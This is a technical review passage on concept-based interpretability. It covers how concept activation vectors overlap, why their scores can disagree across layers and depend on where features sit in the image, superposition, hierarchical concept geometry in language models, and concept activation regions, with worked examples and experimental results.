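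The two directions can be much further apart than 44 degrees. If the strong noise lay only 5 degrees from the concept's direction, the discriminant would be about 79 degrees from the concept's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves more generally that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost perpendicular. Two different features can also have representation vectors that point in almost the same direction. Neither is possible if all the vectors must have a length close to 1. In the 79-degree case, the readout vector must be about five times as long as the concept's vector to give a reading of 1 when the concept is present.

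Pahde and colleagues based their alternative to the usual CAV on this distinction, which they took from brain imaging research. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, and they call its weights a filter. Their method instead predicts each activation from the label, which gives a pattern. With yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the difference of averages. It has no settings to tune, and it scales correctly with the activations. If we multiplied one activation by 10, the concept's effect on it and the matching entry of the pattern would also be multiplied by 10, while the corresponding weight in an ordinary logistic regression would shrink by a factor of 10.

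To check which vector is closer to the truth, they needed pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. They made them in three ways:

- **Skin lesions.** They added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma pictures in ISIC2019, a collection for detecting skin cancer.
- **Hand X-rays.** They brightened 20 per cent of the pictures in one of five age groups.
- **Synthetic birds.** They generated ten classes of bird, each defined by a single part such as a wing or beak, and randomised all the other parts.

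The difference between the activations of the two pictures in a pair is the true direction for that picture. On all three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the pattern was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were. Rescaling the activations first, which people often skip, narrowed this gap but did not close it. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with and without the concept, as we would expect from the second example.

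They then tested the effect on TCAV scores. A network that classifies the synthetic birds correctly must use the defining parts, so its scores for those parts should be far from 0.5. With patterns, the scores for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, were as far from 0.5 as possible. With classifier weights, they were often closer. For a third network, ResNet18, every method got a perfect result. Since scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, this measure shows that the network is sensitive to the part but not that the sign is right.

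Pahde and colleagues also retrained networks to ignore the timestamps, using a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV. ResNet18's accuracy on skin pictures that all had a timestamp rose from 54 to 73 per cent with the pattern-based CAV, compared with 60 per cent for the best classifier-based CAV. However, its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84 to 76 per cent, while the classifier-based versions lost at most two points. With the pattern-based CAV, the network may have learned to ignore something useful along with the timestamp.

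A difference of averages is guaranteed to give the right direction only if everything else in the activations is unrelated to the label. The diagonal noise met this condition, but the second concept in the first example did not, and there the difference of averages gave a cosine of 0.98 instead of 0. Real concepts are usually more like those in the first example. The CelebA attribute vectors that overlapped so much were pattern-based CAVs, used by Erogullari and colleagues.

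The choice of method depends on the purpose. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present, for example in a bottleneck model built on top of a trained network. For TCAV and for changing a model's behaviour, the pattern is the better starting point, but it requires probe pictures in which the concept doesn't occur together with other concepts.

### Concepts that exclude each other

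If a picture shows only one object, that object can't be both entirely red and entirely blue. Nicolson and colleagues found that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts like these often have negative cosine similarity, so the vector for red also encodes "not blue" and "not green". They interpret this as reasoning built into the model's activations.

The same result can arise without any such reasoning. Suppose a network gives red, green and blue three perpendicular directions, and each colour appears in a third of the pictures. The average of the red pictures is (1, 0, 0), and the average of the others is (0, ½, ½). The CAV for red is therefore (1, −½, −½), and the CAV for green is (−½, 1, −½). Their cosine is −0.5. With k equally common colours, the cosine is −1/(k − 1), or about −0.11 for ten colours. We should therefore expect a negative cosine between exclusive concepts when each is compared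 with all the rest, and only a value well below this baseline would suggest that the network itself represents them as opposites.

### Concepts that contain each other

Every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so a vector for "dog" that had nothing in common with the one for "animal" would be strange. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose a precise form for this overlap. The vector for a narrower concept is the vector for the broader one plus a perpendicular refinement:

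v_mammal = v_animal + r, with r · v_animal = 0.

Changing the vector for "bird" to the vector for "fish" should change which animal a language model writes about, but not the probability that it writes about an animal at all. The difference between the two vectors must then be perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

This form predicts large cosines between related concepts. If v_animal and the refinement both have length 1, the cosine between "mammal" and "animal" is 0.71. If "bird" has its own refinement of length 1, perpendicular to the one for "mammal", the cosine between "mammal" and "bird" is 0.5. This overlap correctly represents what the concepts share, so removing it would make the vectors less accurate.

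Park and colleagues tested the prediction on the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3. Each model has a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), which it uses to compute the token's logit. They used these token vectors to estimate vectors for more than 900 concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. After rescaling the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction, they found the predicted perpendicular refinements.

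*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this is trivially true in spaces with many dimensions and appears even where it shouldn't. Averages of random vectors show how that could happen. In such a space, 100 random vectors of length 1 are almost perpendicular to one another. Suppose the average of all of them is labeled "animal" and the average of any 20 of them "mammal". The dot product of the two averages is about 20/(20 × 100) = 0.01, which is also about the squared length of "animal". The difference between the averages is therefore almost perpendicular to "animal", even though the vectors are random and the labels arbitrary. This happens only because the vectors averaged for the narrower concept are also included in the average for the broader one.

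Park replied with a test that removes this cause by estimating the vectors for the broader and narrower concepts from separate data, so that they no longer had words in common. The perpendicularity disappeared for shuffled vectors, as the calculation with random averages predicts, but remained for the model's real vectors. This is a good answer to the objection about perpendicularity, and it means that the geometry does reflect the meanings of the words.

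It still doesn't follow that the model arranges its concepts this way because the arrangement is useful. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. For a small family tree of organisms, they fitted the normalised co-occurrence of two words as

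f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d),

where d is the number of steps between the words in the tree. Each extra step reduces it by about 71 per cent. They proved that, when co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance like this, the main directions of variation in the word vectors follow the tree from its broadest branches to its finest. One direction separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

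They found this pattern in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence. Vectors built only from the fitted formula also had nearly perpendicular refinements. This last result is less conclusive than the others, because the word samples for a broader concept and a narrower one still overlapped considerably, and shared words can produce the same effect. But since word2vec shows the same pattern, it is hard to treat the geometry as evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. A broader concept and a narrower one, such as "animal" and "bird", overlap at least partly because people write about them together.

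All of these tests use the fixed token vectors at the end of the model, whereas most CAVs come from earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out this limit and adds that the method of Park and colleagues can't handle names longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. Its own method learns a linear map from the activation for a narrower concept at one layer to the activation for a broader one at a later layer, for example from "Tokyo" to "Japan". The evidence for images is less detailed. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Tetkova and colleagues in which concepts with similar meanings had more closely aligned CAVs.

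### More features than dimensions

The directions of two concepts can overlap even if the concepts are unrelated and never appear together. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, and a network may need to represent many more properties of its inputs than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls these properties "features" and uses "superposition" to mean storing more features than there are dimensions. Superposition is possible because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

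They demonstrated it in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The result depended on how often each feature was absent:

- When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three.
- When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions.
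- At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.31. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its two neighbours also appear to be active with strength 0.31. The network can filter this out by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero.

The filter fails when several features are active at once. Suppose features 1 and 3 are active and feature 2, which lies between them, is not. Their sum points exactly in the direction of feature 2. The reading for feature 2 is 0.62, while the readings for features 1 and 3 are only 0.19 each because the two partly cancel out. After the subtraction, the network detects feature 2 and misses features 1 and 3. Superposition works well only if such combinations are rare, which is why it appeared only when most features were absent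 most of the time.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes the toy models as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations. If feature directions in real networks were random, superposition would cause only slight overlap between any two of them. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's token vectors, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02. That is far too small to explain the similarity between "smiling" and "high cheekbones", or the average of 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" in ResNet-50. Many slight overlaps could still add up if many features were active together.

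But there is good reason to think that the placement of features is not random. A forum post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that superposition alone doesn't determine where each feature goes, and that the positions matter. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that the positions depend partly on which features occur together. Most earlier work had studied features that occur independently, for which any overlap is noise. When features were correlated, the paper's networks placed those that were often active together so that they reinforced each other, and this overlap helped the networks recover them. The arrangement was more common in networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and it produced clusters of related meanings like those in real language models.

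*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace because the relationships between them matter. Its example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" share one subspace, and "heads" and "tails" share another, perpendicular to the first. Changing "rock" therefore necessarily affects "paper" and "scissors", but not "heads" or "tails". Better probe images and a better estimator would not remove this kind of overlap, because it is part of how the network represents the concepts.

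## How can overlapping directions make an explanation wrong?

Overlap between two concept vectors misleads users who treat the score for one concept as a measure of that concept alone. To test whether this happens, we need a network whose basis for its predictions we already know, and we rarely know this for networks trained on photographs. Nicolson and colleagues therefore generated a dataset of pictures called Elements. They used it to study overlap and two related problems: the CAVs for one concept may differ between layers, and a CAV may encode where in the picture the concept appears.

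### Red triangles

Each Elements picture is a 256-pixel square with four simple objects. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid). Size, brightness and position also vary. Every combination of two or three of the named properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". That makes 69 classes, and one picture can belong to several.

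The network is small, with six convolutional layers. On a larger version of the dataset, it was 99.98 per cent accurate on new pictures. A network must tell the colours, shapes and textures apart to get all these classes right, so we know roughly what a correct explanation looks like. For "striped triangles", stripes and triangles should have high scores, and all other concepts should have low or insignificant scores.

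Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on each of three versions of the dataset. These differ only in how closely red and triangles go together, which also changes what the probe pictures can show:

| Training set | Probe pictures for "red" | Probe pictures for "triangle" | Cosine of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | Red objects of any shape | Triangles of any colour | Not positive |
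| Only triangles may be red | Red triangles | Triangles of any colour | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangle always together | Red triangles | Red triangles | Almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

They attribute the rise in the cosine to the growing association between the two concepts, but the probe pictures change along with the network. In the last version, the two concepts have the same kind of probe pictures, so their CAVs would be similar in any network. Testing all three networks with the same pictures would separate the two causes.

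The vectors for different colours had negative cosines with each other, as did those for different shapes. In the larger version, with six colours and five shapes, these cosines were closer to zero, and the average for each group roughly followed the number of concepts in it. This fits the baseline of −1/(k − 1) for k mutually exclusive concepts, so the choice of comparison pictures may be enough to explain the negative cosines. A shortage of dimensions is an unlikely cause, because the network has far more neurons than there are concepts.

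In the main result, for the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers with the first training set, but red also had a high score with the second. Of 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of them correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red for this class, and that the overlap between the CAVs made the score for red misleading.

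### Is the score wrong, or only the label?

The probe pictures alone could produce this result. In the second version, a picture for "red" shows four red triangles, because no other red objects exist. A classifier that separates these pictures from random ones can use the shape as well as the colour.

Consider a simplified network that sees one object at a time. Its first activation is 1 for a red object and 0 otherwise, and its second is 1 for a triangle and 0 otherwise. The logit is three times the second activation, so the network ignores red completely. If all permitted combinations are equally common, the differences of averages for "red" are

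first version: (1, ¼) − (⅓, ¼) = (⅔, 0)

second version: (1, 1) − (1/9, ⅓) = (8/9, ⅔).

The gradient is (0, 3), so the sensitivity to "red" is 0 in the first version and 2 in the second. The TCAV score for red is therefore 1 in the second version, although the network doesn't use red.

The sensitivity of 2 is measured correctly. A step along this vector does raise the output, because it makes the activation more like that of a triangle. The only error is in the vector's label. If the user had called it "red triangle", the explanation would have been correct and the high score unsurprising.

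The real network may still have used red. It classified all 2,374 pictures correctly, including the green and blue striped triangles that belong to the class, so it can recognize the class without red. But in this version of the dataset every red object is a triangle, so a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle would also make no mistakes. It would make mistakes only on pictures that the dataset excludes, such as red striped squares.

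Either kind of network could therefore produce the high score. One way to tell them apart is to generate red striped squares and blue striped squares, and check whether the red ones get a higher logit for "striped triangles". However, the training data contained no red squares, so the network may behave strangely on them.

It is safer to keep the shape constant and compare red triangles with green and blue ones. In the simplified network, the CAV becomes (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), and the sensitivity drops to the correct value, 0. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives similar advice for finding a confounder, a property that accompanies a class without defining it. The training pictures for the CAV should usually all come from one class, because otherwise the vector may mix the confounder with the concepts that define the class.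 The triangle comparison won't work for the third version of Elements, which has no green or blue triangles.

Labels can go wrong in the same way with real photographs. Nicolson and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were bicycle, road and hedge. Many of the example pictures for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road.

### A concept the network never saw

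Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, set up a case where the network could not have learned to use the concept. They trained a VGG16 network on pictures of skin lesions, none of which contained the outline of a microscope lens. They then added this outline to the pictures they used for the explanations, more often for melanoma than for other lesions. Across nine such sets of pictures, the correlation between the outline and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94.

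The network was the same every time, so the importance of the lens should have stayed at zero. When measured with a linear probe, it rose with the correlation, reaching 12 per cent of the total importance of all the concepts and classes in the comparison. The two CAV-based scores were high throughout and drifted up and down.

The second test used a network that had learned to rely on the lens and had been trained on pictures without timestamps. When timestamps appeared alongside the lens in the test pictures, the pattern-based CAV assigned them about 9 per cent of the total importance. The ordinary CAV assigned them between 0.5 and 11 per cent, and its figure changed sharply between similar sets of pictures. An even split among the nine artefacts and nine classes would give each about 5.6 per cent.

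This is strong evidence against using a probe's accuracy to measure importance, because the score changed with the pictures while the network stayed fixed. It is weaker evidence against CAVs, because a network can respond to an object that wasn't in its training data. A lens that darkens part of the picture might well change the output, and then some sensitivity to the lens would be real, even though the network hadn't learned it as a shortcut.

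Rane and colleagues propose an alternative, ICON, which analyses all the concepts together and assigns any variation they share to the one that contributes most. It gave both artefacts less than 1 per cent in the last two layers. The assignment rule suits a search for false alarms, but it could hide a concept that the network uses, if a stronger one usually accompanies it.

### One concept in two layers

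A user of TCAV has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the answer. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into those of a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector v₁ in the earlier layer and a vector v₂ in the later one consistent if

f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

for every input. Adding v₁ early then has exactly the same effect as adding v₂ later. Rearranging gives v₂ = f(a₁ + v₁) − f(a₁), so this difference has to be the same for every picture.

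If f is linear, adding v₁ to its input always changes its output by the same vector, v₂. But networks also contain non-linear steps, most often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a ReLU applied to a single activation, with v₁ = 1. The output changes by 1 if the activation starts at 2, by 0.5 if it starts at −0.5, and by 0 if it starts at −3, so no single v₂ works for all three. Nicolson and colleagues proved that, for any differentiable f, a single v₂ works for every input only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly with period v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have this form for a given CAV.

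The network itself is not contradictory. For any one picture, a tiny step v₁ in the earlier layer corresponds to the step Jv₁ in the later one, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. By the chain rule, the sensitivities are equal:

∇h₁ · v₁ = ∇h₂ · (Jv₁).

Here h₁ and h₂ are the rest of the network after each layer. J varies from picture to picture, but TCAV uses one vector per layer for all pictures. When two layers give different scores for "cross", the scores are for different directions with the same label.

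To measure the mismatch, Nicolson and colleagues took small steps along the "striped" vectors of ResNet-50 and computed the distance between the two sides of the equation. Even a v₂ optimised to minimise this distance left some error. The ordinary CAV left more error than that but less than vectors from random pictures, so the CAVs of two layers are related but not interchangeable.

They suspect that each layer represents a different component of the concept. Images generated to match the CAVs for "car" support this, because the images for earlier layers contain box-like shapes and those for later layers contain recognisable sections of cars.

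Overlapping directions can seriously affect a concept's scores. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the CAV classifiers for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate in both. In ResNet-50, stripes raised the output for "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer tested, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes. The classifiers for stripes were over 96 per cent accurate in every layer, so their accuracy doesn't show which layer's result to trust.

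To find out how common such contradictions are, they measured how far the significant scores for a concept and a class agree in direction across layers:

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs below 0.5 | 158 (23%) | 13 (14%) |
| Pairs below 0.2 | 38 (6%) | 7 (7%) |

For Elements, almost a quarter of the concept-class pairs scored below 0.5, although the averages look good. This matters because a user usually wants to know about one concept and one class. The measure also covers only significant scores, so it would probably miss a case like the tiger, where one layer shows an effect and the others show none.

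*E-TCAV* (2026) measures agreement differently, as one minus the difference between two layers' scores, averaged over the concepts. By this measure, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 agree less (0.7) than scores of 0.55 and 0.45 (0.9), although only the second pair falls on opposite sides of 0.5. The measure is useful for deciding whether one layer can substitute for another, but less useful for finding contradictions.

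Making concept scores agree across layers doesn't make the explanation right either. He et al. found that, in one layer of GoogLeNet, every concept they tested had a high score for "zebra". When they fused a concept's vectors from different layers into one, the scores were much steadier across layers. But if the vector for stripes is mixed with grassland in every layer, the fused vector will be mixed too, even if its scores are steady.

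### Stripes on the left, stripes on the right

The activations of a convolutional layer form a grid, with a list of numbers for each position in the picture. TCAV joins these lists into one long vector, so a CAV has separate entries for the left and right sides of the picture. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues visualize this by computing the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each position, which they call the spatial norm. A map of these norms shows which parts of the picture can contribute to the score. When they put the red objects on the left of the probe pictures, the norms were high on the left and close to zero elsewhere. They couldn't move the objects in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges, and the norms were again higher in the visible part.

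To make use of this, they trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", and computed separate CAVs for each side. For this class, "striped left" and "triangle left" had high scores, while "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from chance. These scores correctly showed that the class depends on position. The ordinary CAVs for "striped" and "triangle" also had high scores, but would have missed this dependence. The same test on a vision transformer, a network without convolutional layers, also showed a difference between left and right, but a much smaller one.

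With ordinary probe pictures, the average of 30 maps for "striped" was uniform, but each CAV's map had its own pattern of strong and weak regions, which depended on the random pictures the CAV was trained with. A user who trains a single CAV may therefore get a score for stripes in some arbitrary part of the picture.

### A melanoma classifier

Elements is artificial, so Nicolson and colleagues also tried their checks on the skin cancer classifier with the overlapping CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures. They based it on earlier work by Yan and colleagues, who had used CAVs to examine skin cancer diagnosis but did not make their data public. The classifier had an AUC of 0.91, which means it rates a randomly chosen picture of a melanoma as more suspicious than one of a benign lesion 91 per cent of the time.

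They took the concepts from a collection in which experts had labelled 12 clinical signs, including regular and irregular streaks, a blue-whitish veil, and typical and atypical pigmentation. They also labelled three possible confounders themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept had 70 pictures and 30 CAVs.

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, gives a likely reason why random comparison pictures worked so badly for the clinical signs. Such pictures are suitable only if the concept is rare, but these signs are common in pictures of skin lesions. The confounders are visually simpler, and their classifiers were 80 to 90 per cent accurate, compared with at most 75 per cent for the signs.

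Irregular and atypical clinical signs had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many of the scores agreed across layers, and they changed little whether the comparison pictures were random or labelled "absent". A user who checked only statistical significance and agreement between layers might have concluded that the network relies on these signs as a doctor does.

The cosines between the CAVs are evidence against this. The thesis gives them for ten of the signs in one late layer. With random comparison pictures, the cosines between the regular and irregular forms of a sign ranged from −0.03 to 0.04. With "absent" pictures, they ranged from 0.07 to 0.13. These figures seem small, but two CAVs for the *same* sign had a cosine of only 0.27 to 0.43, because each was trained with different comparison pictures.

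We can correct for this noise by dividing the cosine between two signs by the geometric mean of the cosines within each sign. For regular and irregular vascular structures, each compared with "absent" pictures, this gives 0.11/√(0.38 × 0.33), or about 0.31, so the averaged vectors for these two opposite signs share a good deal.

The random comparison pictures remove this problem but leave another. The vectors for four of the irregular or atypical signs (pigmentation, dots and globules, streaks, and pigment network) had cosines of 0.06 to 0.14 with one another, higher than with their regular counterparts. All four signs are warning signs for melanoma, so their vectors may partly encode a general resemblance to melanoma. That would be enough to produce high scores for the melanoma class, even if the network ignored the streaks and globules themselves.

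Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores. This seems right, and it is a reason to be cautious about agreement between layers, which was good here even for classifiers that did little better than guessing.

The vectors for the confounders were more trustworthy, but their results were unclear. The spatial norms for "dark corners" were high in the corners, as expected, at least in the earlier layers. Those for "dark borders" were high only at the top, which suggested that the vector didn't represent the other borders. Randomly flipping the probe images barely changed the maps, but it made the classifiers more accurate and more of the scores significant.

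Even then, the evidence that the network is sensitive to dark corners was weak because the scores varied a lot. For rulers, one layer indicated a positive influence on the melanoma prediction and a later layer indicated a negative one. The two layers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, and the method provides no way to choose between their results.

### What the checks can and can't repair

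Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers, checking that the similarities between related concepts are as expected, and plotting the spatial norms. They also warn that a positive score may come from an overlapping concept. They reviewed papers that use CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and found these checks in almost none of them. The checks are worth the effort because they can prevent mistakes.

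The checks are more useful for rejecting an explanation than for correcting it. If layers give conflicting results, there may be no basis for choosing between them, as the ruler example shows. To compare cosines, the user has to know how similar two concepts should be, and can only compare concepts they have thought of and labelled. A CAV for "ruler" could be perpendicular to all the other vectors in the table and still encode the kind of clinic that photographs lesions with a ruler. Spatial norms require activations arranged in a grid, so Nicolson and colleagues couldn't use them for the vision transformer.

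Once the checks have raised a doubt, settling it takes a test that doesn't depend on the vector. For example, Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, and an analysis with ICON suggested that it was mainly detecting sex. When they retrained it on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0 to 53.3 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The smaller sample may explain part of the drop, but this is much more direct evidence than a score along a vector labelled "sex".

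## What changes if a concept is a region and not a direction?

A concept activation vector represents "more striped" as the same direction everywhere in latent space. Crabbé and van der Schaar made the first systematic attempt to do without that vector. They represent a concept as a part of latent space, possibly in several pieces, where examples of the concept predominate, and call this a concept activation region (CAR).

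### Four animals

Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a network that sorts pictures into tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so the boundary between any two classes in that layer is flat, and training pushes the network to place the classes on opposite sides of it. Nothing pushes the network to put a flat boundary between the striped animals (tigers and zebras) and the unstriped ones (lions and cows).

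Suppose the layer has two activations and the animals lie at the corners of a square:

- tiger at (1, 1)
- zebra at (−1, −1)
- lion at (1, −1)
- cow at (−1, 1)

A line can separate any one animal from the other three. For example, only the tiger's activations add up to more than 1. But no line separates the tiger and the zebra from the lion and the cow. A linear classifier gives each animal the score w · a + b, where a is the animal's activations, and classifies it as striped if the score is positive. The tiger and the zebra are at opposite points, and so are the lion and the cow, so each pair's scores add up to 2b. This sum must be positive if the tiger and the zebra are both classified as striped, but it can't be positive if neither the lion nor the cow is.

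The difference of averages does no better, because the striped animals and the others both average (0, 0), which makes the CAV zero. The activations still distinguish the two groups, since the two numbers have the same sign for striped animals and opposite signs for the others.

### From examples to a region

The smoothness assumption behind CAR, that neighbouring points in dense areas belong to the same region, is weak enough to cover this case. To measure how near two points are, the method uses a kernel κ, a function of two points that is larger the closer they are. With N examples of each kind, the concept density at a point a is

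ρ(a) = (1/N) Σ κ(a, aᵢ⁺) − (1/N) Σ κ(a, aᵢ⁻),

where the aᵢ⁺ are the activations of examples with the concept and the aᵢ⁻ those of examples without it.

With the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the points, the tiger contributes 1 at its own position and the zebra, with d² = 8, contributes 0.02, for an average of 0.51. The lion and the cow, each with d² = 4, contribute 0.14 each. The density at the tiger is the difference, 0.51 − 0.14 = 0.37. It is also 0.37 at the zebra, and −0.37 at the lion and the cow. Across the whole plane, the density is positive wherever the two activations have the same sign, so the region consists of two opposite quadrants.

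Computing the density requires comparing each new picture with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector classifier with the same kind of kernel to define the region. The classifier also computes a weighted sum of kernel values, but it learns the weights and sets many of them to zero, which reduces the number of comparisons.

The TCAR score, the counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's examples that fall in the concept's region. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs fall in the region for stripes, the score is 0.9.

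The density also yields a heat map for each concept, because any method that measures how much each pixel matters to a class can measure how much it matters to ρ(g(x)) instead. For stripes, the map of a zebra photograph should highlight the animal and not the grass. Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried a density that took less computation because it used only the examples with non-zero weights, but the importance scores often vanished, since a Gaussian kernel is close to zero a short distance from each example. With the full density, the maps differed from ordinary heat maps and mostly from one another. The exceptions made sense, such as the correlation of 0.71 between the maps for "loop" and "curvature" in handwritten digits.

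### Does the region depend on the coordinates?

Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that CAR explanations stay the same under any isometry of the latent space, such as a rotation, reflection or shift, if the kernel depends only on distance. An isometry preserves every distance and therefore every kernel value, and the density and the classifier depend only on those values. This invariance is a sensible requirement because we can rotate a layer's activations and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the network's outputs.

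But we can also stretch the activations and undo the stretch in the weights that read them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models have identical outputs, then under standard conditions an affine map turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. Affine maps include stretches and shears as well as rotations. In the animal example, suppose we divide the second activation by 10 and multiply the weights that read it by 10. Every output stays the same, but the density at the tiger falls from 0.37 to less than 0.01. The region survives here because the example is perfectly symmetrical. With noisy data, its boundary could move.

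TCAV passes this stricter test when the CAV is computed as a difference of averages. A stretch changes the CAV and the gradient in opposite ways, so the sign of the sensitivity doesn't change. The isometry result is correct, but it isn't an advantage over TCAV.

### How well do regions fit?

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested CAR on three networks. The first recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with concepts such as "loop" and "vertical line". The second separates normal from abnormal heartbeats in electrocardiograms (ECGs), with four types of abnormal beat as concepts. The third, an Inception-v3 image classifier, identifies the 200 bird species, and its concepts are the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues used. They trained the concept classifiers on 200 examples with each concept and 200 without it, then tested them on 100 new ones.

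The curved boundaries were substantially more accurate than the flat ones, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the number of dimensions, since a flat boundary separates a few hundred examples more easily in a space with more dimensions. The last hidden layer of the digit network has only five activations. If each digit were a single point in general position, a flat boundary in that layer could divide the ten digits into two groups in 764 of the 1,024 possible ways. With nine or more activations, it could divide them in all 1,024.

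The digit network is an unusually hard case for linear classifiers. On the bird attributes, the CAR classifiers were 93 per cent accurate in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3. When Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the test with a ResNet-50, CAR averaged 89 per cent and the linear classifiers 87 per cent, so using a region instead of a vector improved accuracy only slightly.

Regions also vary with the choice of comparison pictures, as CAVs do. Wenkmann and Garreau measured this in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In one layer, the variance of the region followed 2.91/N + 0.0168, where N is the number of random pictures per run. At N = 200, the constant term accounts for more than half of the variance, and using more random pictures would not reduce that term.

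The main result in favour of CAR concerns its scores. For each class and concept, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the TCAR and TCAV scores with the true proportion of the class's examples that show the concept, according to human labels. They used the last hidden layer of each network. The correlations were:

| Network | TCAR and true proportion | TCAV and true proportion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
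| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Some TCAV scores looked plainly wrong, such as one linking American crows to yellow wings. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks learn the concepts as intended, despite these scores.

### Presence is not sensitivity

The comparison is unfair to TCAV because the two scores measure different things. TCAR depends only on where the activations lie, not on h, the part of the network that turns them into an output. If we replaced h's weights with random ones, every TCAR score would stay the same.

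TCAR therefore measures whether a concept is present, not whether the output is sensitive to it. Every bird has wings, so a correct TCAR score for "wings" would be 1 for all 200 species, although wings can't help the network tell them apart. The benchmark also measures presence, so a method that ignored the network and read the human labels would get a perfect correlation.

TCAV was also at a disadvantage in this layer. With logits, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 there, so its score can't match a proportion in between. Crabbé and van der Schaar define sensitivity with class probabilities, so the sign can vary between pictures, but there is still no reason for the share of positive signs to match the share of crows with yellow wings. A fairer comparison of regions with directions would count how many of a class's examples fall on the concept's side of the flat boundary. In the ResNet-50,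 where the two classifiers were almost equally accurate, that count would probably be close to the TCAR score. In the other three networks, the gap might well be larger.

A high correlation can also hide a systematic error. Suppose the classifier is right for 93 per cent of pictures with the concept and 93 per cent of pictures without it. A class that always shows the concept then scores 0.93 instead of 1, and a class that never does scores 0.07 instead of 0, but the scores still correlate perfectly with the true proportions.

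One of the robustness tests illustrates the difference between presence and sensitivity. Crabbé and van der Schaar made small changes to digit pictures, chosen to shift the network's predictions as much as possible. TCAR's correlation with the true proportions was still 0.90 when they had altered every test picture. That stability is good in a measure of presence, but a score that stays the same when the outputs change doesn't explain those outputs.

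### Has the network learned the concept at all?

In the digit test, the concept labels depend only on the class, so every 8 is labelled as having a loop and every 1 as having none. A classifier that can draw a boundary around any group of digits will detect "loop" perfectly, even if the network has learned nothing about loops beyond what it needs to recognise each digit.

The same problem occurs with the four animals. The region for stripes is also the region for "has a five-letter name", since "tiger" and "zebra" have five letters and "lion" and "cow" don't, but the network has not learned English spelling from photographs. The usual argument for linear probes is that a flexible classifier may construct a concept that the network has not learned.

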